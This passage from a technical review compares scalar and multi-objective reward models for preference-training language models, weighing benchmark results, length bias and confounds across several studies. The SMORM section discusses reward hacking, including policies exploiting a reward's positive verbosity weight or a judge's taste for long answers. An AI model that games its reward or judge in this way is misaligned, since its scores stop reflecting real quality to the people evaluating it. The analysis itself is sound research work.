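The evidence for checklists comes more from instruction following than from chat. On FollowBench, which measures how often an answer satisfies all of its constraints, checklists raised the score by 3.9 points, while Skywork lowered it by 1.9. The difference was largest for constraints on content, where the starting model scored 60.0%, the checklist model 66.4% and the Skywork model 52.8%.

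On IFEval's strict measure, scores with the checklists held steady, while every other arm lost between 2.3 and 4.5 points. IFEval applies fixed rules, so a judge's preference for long answers can't affect the result. The policy's own verbosity still can, because a model that writes more is more likely to break a word limit or add text around a requested format. Skywork's scores fit that explanation: its strict accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68.0%, but its accuracy on the loose measure, which cleans up the answer slightly before checking it, rose from 75.0% to 75.8%. Most of the drop in strict accuracy evidently came from how the model presented its answers. The paper notes that IFEval scores varied moderately between training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

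Both kinds of reward model helped on InFoBench, another test of detailed instructions. The starting model satisfied 78.1% of requirements, compared with 82.0% after training with Skywork, 83.5% with ArmoRM and 84.1% with checklists. So a scalar reward doesn't always make a model worse at following instructions, and the checklists' advantage is clearest where the constraints are strict.

### Relabelling the same answers with ArmoRM

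Meng and colleagues provide the best evidence for a multi-objective gain that length doesn't explain. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine methods on pairs labelled by PairRM, and later repeated the experiment using ArmoRM labels.

| Method | Raw win rate, PairRM → ArmoRM | LC win rate, PairRM → ArmoRM | Length (characters), PairRM → ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 40.5% → 47.5% | 44.7% → 53.7% | 1,825 → 1,777 |
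| DPO | 37.9% → 47.5% | 40.3% → 48.2% | 1,883 → 2,000 |
| R-DPO | 37.8% → 45.8% | 41.1% → 48.0% | 1,854 → 1,933 |
| IPO | 35.6% → 42.4% | 35.6% → 46.8% | 1,983 → 1,830 |
| ORPO | 27.4% → 33.8% | 28.5% → 38.1% | 1,888 → 1,803 |
| RRHF | 28.4% → 31.6% | 31.3% → 37.9% | 1,805 → 1,700 |
| CPO | 32.2% → 36.4% | 28.9% → 34.1% | 2,166 → 2,086 |
| SLiC-HF | 27.5% → 32.5% | 26.9% → 33.9% | 1,977 → 1,938 |
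| KTO | 31.8% → 32.1% | 33.1% → 34.1% | 1,909 → 1,878 |

With ArmoRM's labels, all nine methods improved on both raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates, by an average of 5.6 and 7.2 points respectively. Answers became 38 characters shorter on average, and seven of the methods produced shorter answers, so an increase in length can't account for these gains.

Answers sometimes got longer despite ArmoRM's verbosity correction. DPO's grew by 117 characters and R-DPO's by 79, even though R-DPO's loss penalises length. For both methods, the raw gain was larger than the length-controlled gain.

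DPO and R-DPO together form something close to the four-arm design, because R-DPO is DPO with a length penalty:

| LC win rate | DPO | R-DPO | Effect of length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM labels | 40.3% | 41.1% | +0.8 |
| ArmoRM labels | 48.2% | 48.0% | −0.2 |
| Effect of ArmoRM labels | +7.9 | +6.9 | |

The labels matter much more than the penalty, and their effect is nearly the same with or without it. But the penalty was mild, removing only 29 characters with PairRM's labels and 67 with ArmoRM's, which weakens the test. The test is also weaker because ArmoRM had already corrected its attributes for verbosity, so the plain DPO arm already included some length control.

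A larger difficulty is that the two labellers differ in much more than form. ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters, while PairRM is far smaller. According to Zhang and colleagues, ArmoRM's attribute scores drew on about 585,000 rated examples and its gate on about a million preference pairs. Meng and colleagues credit the gain to a stronger reward model, not to the use of separate attributes. The scalar reward model on which ArmoRM's attributes and gate were built would be a closer match, since it shares ArmoRM's network. Labelling the pairs with it would show what the attributes added.

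Changing the training settings can also shift the LC win rate by as much as this gain. SimPO's two settings, $\beta$ and the required margin, changed along with the labels. With ArmoRM's labels and the original learning rate, SimPO reached an LC win rate of 53.7%. Halving the learning rate reduced that to 44.6%, almost exactly the PairRM result. A high LC win rate can also accompany a serious loss of ability elsewhere. At the original learning rate, accuracy on school maths problems, tested without worked examples, fell from the starting model's 78.5% to 57.4%. With the learning rate halved, it was 77.0%.

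ArmoRM's labels don't seem to be responsible for the drop in score. In a separate test on the same kind of problems, with five worked examples, the starting model scored 68.7%. SimPO training lowered that to 50.7% with PairRM's labels and 55.7% with ArmoRM's.

Human votes give some further support. Meng and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it on ArmoRM's labels, and it rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena. But its AlpacaEval answers also grew from 1,571 to 1,833 characters, and there was no scalar arm for comparison, so the votes support the training recipe as a whole but don't show what ArmoRM's attributes contributed.

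### Matched ratings and preference labels

The labellers don't differ in this way in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where Wang and colleagues collected ratings and preferences for the same pairs of answers. On RewardBench, regression on helpfulness alone beat regression on all five attributes by only 0.6 points, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored between the two. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so that lead is about 18 tasks if each counts equally.

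Wang and colleagues chose the five-attribute model's aggregation weights by searching on RewardBench itself, trying every value from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each attribute. That gives about four million combinations, although many rank the answers identically. The model with a single helpfulness score had no weights to adjust and still did slightly better, which makes the five-attribute model's result look even weaker.

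One possible reason is that the preference labels already reflected the attributes. Annotators explained their choices in writing, and Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the explanations. Helpfulness appeared in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3% and verbosity in 23.6%. When annotators weigh concision before choosing an answer, a separate verbosity rating adds less information. The result may not carry over to preference data collected without such careful guidelines.

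RewardBench scores don't indicate how long a trained policy's answers will be, and they don't reliably predict the policy's quality either. In the checklist experiments, the checklist scores were less accurate than Skywork's reward in every RewardBench category with published figures for both, but training on the checklist scores produced a policy that followed instructions better.

An appendix to the same work does compare policies. All the runs below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

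| Training | Length on MT-Bench (characters) | LC win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,729 | 38.1% | 55.7 |
| PPO, scalar reward | 1,843 | 43.8% | 58.6 |
| PPO, attribute-based reward | 1,506 | 38.2% | 49.3 |
| DPO, direct preference labels | 1,502 | 40.4% | 52.8 |
| DPO, labels derived from helpfulness ratings | 1,609 | 32.6% | 47.7 |

With PPO, the scalar reward lengthened answers by 7% and the attribute-based reward shortened them by 13%. The scalar arm's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate is still 5.6 points higher than the attribute-based arm's, with a standard error of about 2.2. The attribute-based arm's rate is no higher than the starting model's. Its Arena-Hard score fell by 6.4 points, but Arena-Hard scores have no length correction here, so part of the fall may reflect shorter answers. No raw AlpacaEval win rates are available, so we can't tell how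 much the length correction changed the result.

This comparison isn't matched either. The scalar reward model was built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and scored 94.1% on RewardBench. The attribute-based one was an earlier model built on Llama-3-70B and scored 88.8%. The scalar arm also had a second round of PPO, while a second round didn't help the attribute-based arm. The description of the runs omits the aggregation weights, so a reader can't tell whether verbosity had any weight in training.

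The two DPO arms used the same training set-up, and both used scalar signals. One was trained on annotators' direct preferences, and the other on pairs that treated the answer with the higher helpfulness rating as preferred. The direct-preference arm scored 7.8 LC points higher with answers 107 characters shorter. Changing how annotators expressed an overall judgment therefore had a larger effect than the apparent difference between the two PPO rewards. A multi-objective arm that turns ratings into pairs may have the same disadvantage, because ratings often tie even when annotators prefer one answer.

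### Training both kinds of reward together

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two signals work best together. Their shared network, SMORM, has a scalar head trained on preference pairs and an attribute head trained on HelpSteer2 ratings. In their main test of reward hacking, they kept only the rated answers that also appeared in the preference data. The ratings therefore added new labels but no new text, which makes the comparison with an ordinary scalar model fairer.

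They used the rewards to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and to pick the best of up to 405 sampled answers. The prompts came from a different source than the reward models' training data. A larger "gold" reward model, fine-tuned on a large preference dataset, was used as a proxy for true quality.

The gold score fell when PPO used the reward from ODIN, the method that separates length from quality, but rose modestly when that reward picked the best answer from a sample. Averaging a scalar model and a separately trained attribute model did better than ODIN in both tests, but worse than an ordinary scalar model in the sampling test. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute model. SMORM had the highest gold scores in both tests.

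The SMORM paper concludes that correcting for length alone doesn't prevent reward hacking. That may be right, but the gold model is itself a scalar preference model and could favour longer answers. If it does, ODIN would lose gold score because it is designed to remove the reward for length. The main text doesn't report the policies' response lengths, so it isn't clear how much of SMORM's advantage over ODIN comes from length.

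SMORM's attribute score may even reward verbosity. The score is the plain average of the attribute head's outputs, and Zhang and colleagues list verbosity as an example of these. If all five HelpSteer2 attributes enter the average, verbosity has a weight of +0.2. In the invented ratings for the two photosynthesis answers, the long answer averages 3.4 and the short one 2.8, a gap of 0.6. Leaving verbosity out reduces the gap to 0.25. If two answers differed only in verbosity, rated 3 and 1, the wordier one would score 0.4 higher. With a positive weight on verbosity, the policy gains by writing more, although Zhang and colleagues expected several attributes to stop it from pursuing helpfulness while neglecting verbosity.

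Their main theorem doesn't remove this concern. Under its assumptions, a response's average attribute score $r_m$ and its scalar score $r_s$ satisfy

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. A high scalar score therefore guarantees a certain average rating, but verbosity can supply part of that average. The inequality doesn't guarantee that the two scores rank answers in the same order either. With $c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, scalar scores of 2.0 and 1.8 guarantee averages of at least 1.5 and 1.3. The actual averages could still be 1.6 and 2.4, which reverses the order.

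The version that uses only the scalar head did about as well as the version that averages both heads. The scalar-only version has no explicit verbosity weight and gives the policy an ordinary scalar reward, so its advantage must come from what the shared network learned from the attribute ratings. On RewardBench, with one backbone and dataset, joint training raised the scalar head's score from 64.2% to 71.0% and the averaged attributes' score from 55.8% to 65.4%, so the scalar head remained more accurate. This is decent evidence for using attribute ratings as extra training data, but weaker evidence for giving the policy a multi-objective reward.

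### When the metric is only a win rate

*AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) claims a 28.5% improvement over earlier preference methods. The method trains on HelpSteer2 with three attributes: helpfulness, correctness and instruction following. It has no verbosity attribute, but its loss divides by answer length, as SimPO's does. It therefore differs from a method such as DPO in how it treats length as well as in its training signal. SimPO trained on overall labels for the same pairs would be a more informative scalar baseline.

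AMoPO's set-up lists the AlpacaEval 2 metric only as "Win Rate", with GPT-4o as the judge. If the 28.5% is a relative gain in raw win rate, verbosity alone could produce a gain that large. When Dubois and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to give more detail, its win rate rose by 28.6% in relative terms. This doesn't show that AMoPO's answers were longer, but readers can't interpret the 28.5% without knowing their length.

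It is also debatable how far AMoPO's signal is multi-objective. As Liu and colleagues write the algorithm, each pair uses the same chosen and rejected answers for all three attributes. Only the prompt changes, to mention the attribute and its score. If the chosen answer is longer, all three parts of the loss push towards the longer answer.

The attribute weights adapt during training, but within narrow limits. For each attribute, AMoPO draws a number from a normal distribution centred on the average probability the model assigns to the tokens, then converts the three numbers into weights that sum to 1. Average probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would give weights of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 before random variation, so most of the variation in the weights could come from the random draw.

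Reporting response length has become more common in 2026. Jang and colleagues, for example, gave both accuracy and length for GDPO. But their task was mathematics, so the results can't show whether a multi-objective gain in chat would remain after controlling for a judge's bias towards longer responses.

### The comparisons side by side

In the table, figures before a slash belong to the scalar arm and figures after it to the multi-objective arm.

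| Scalar arm | Multi-objective arm | Length term | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Length (characters) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork labels, DPO | Checklists, DPO | Requirement against excess information in the checklists | 44.8% / 36.2% | 41.5% / 37.1% | Not reported | Scalar arm leads, by half as much after length control |
| Single judge score, DPO | Four averaged aspects, DPO | Probably in the single-score prompt | 28.8% / 33.7% | 33.4% / 38.7% | Not reported | Gain survives, against a scalar signal that made the model worse |
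| Single judge score, DPO | Checklists, DPO | Probably in both | 28.8% / 36.2% | 33.4% / 37.1% | Not reported | Half of the gain survives |
| PairRM labels, SimPO | ArmoRM labels, SimPO | Loss divides by length in both; ArmoRM also corrects for verbosity | 40.5% / 47.5% | 44.7% / 53.7% | 1,825 / 1,777 | Gain survives, but ArmoRM is a much larger labeller |
| Bradley-Terry reward, PPO | HelpSteer2 attribute reward, PPO | Weights not stated | Not reported | 43.8% / 38.2% | 1,843 / 1,506 (MT-Bench) | Scalar arm leads, with a stronger reward model |
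| Bradley-Terry reward, PPO | SMORM, PPO | Verbosity may have a positive weight | Gold reward instead | Gold reward instead | None in main text | Effect of length unknown |
| Earlier preference methods | AMoPO | Loss divides by length | Metric listed as "Win Rate" | Not among listed metrics | Not among listed metrics | Size of gain can't be interpreted |

The strength of the labeller predicts these LC results better than the form of the signal does. With SimPO, ArmoRM's labels beat those of the much smaller PairRM by 9.0 points. In the checklist experiments, ArmoRM's labels trailed Skywork's by 3.4 points. Skywork is larger than ArmoRM and more accurate on RewardBench (93.8% against 90.4%). The two experiments used different policies and training methods, so this ordering is only suggestive.

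Skywork's lead could also come from GPT-4's preferences, which length control doesn't remove. Wang and colleagues compared Skywork with their own best reward model on the hardest chat tasks in RewardBench. Skywork led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had supplied the correct answers, but the two models were within 2.2 points of each other where people had. Wang and colleagues suggest that Skywork learned GPT-4's preferences from training data that GPT-4 had judged. AlpacaEval's standard judge is also a GPT-4 model, so a policy trained on Skywork's labels may have learned traits that this judge scores highly, whatever the length of its answers. Having people or a judge from another model family grade the same answers would test this without new training.
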